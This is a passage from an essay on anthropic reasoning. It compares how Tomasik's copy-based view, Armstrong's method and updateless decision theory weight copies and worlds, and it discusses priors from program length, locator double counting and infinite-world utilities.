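Tomasik raises another difficulty for his view that "you are all your copies." Suppose 100 computers run program A and two run program B, and neither program can tell which it is. His view doesn't determine how to divide your confidence between A and B, and he has no settled answer. He also says you should care about quantum branches in proportion to their Born weights, because every outcome happens in some branch and no choice would make a difference without the weights. So he accepts unequal weights from physics but rejects those based on the length of an address.

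### What still needs a prior

All of these approaches still need a prior over worlds. Armstrong's method takes the probability of each world as given. That is easy for a fair coin, but someone has to supply the probabilities for two theories of physics. Tomasik also relies on prior probabilities that ignore how many copies each world contains. UDT judges every policy from the prior. Evidence matters because a policy for people with your memories makes no difference in worlds without such people.

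The world program's weight, 2^(−*w*), can supply these priors. Using the combined weight of all the programs that print your data would be wrong, because that weight already includes a term for every copy. If the locators were equally long, a world with *N* copies would get one factor of *N* from its locators and another from adding the copies' gains, which is the double counting in Tomasik's coin example.

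Armstrong's and Tomasik's methods don't use locators for a finite group of copies. The copies' values determine how much each one counts. In UDT, locator length matters only to someone who chooses to care about people in proportion to it.

Infinite worlds make it harder to leave locators out. Armstrong says his theory has no special problem with infinitely many observers if the copies' utilities are bounded or if there are only finitely many options. But a copy who values the unweighted total has unbounded utility, and even with two options, both may be worth infinity. She needs weights with a finite sum or some other way to compare the options. Locators with prefix-free codes would give her such weights, and so would any other series with a finite sum.
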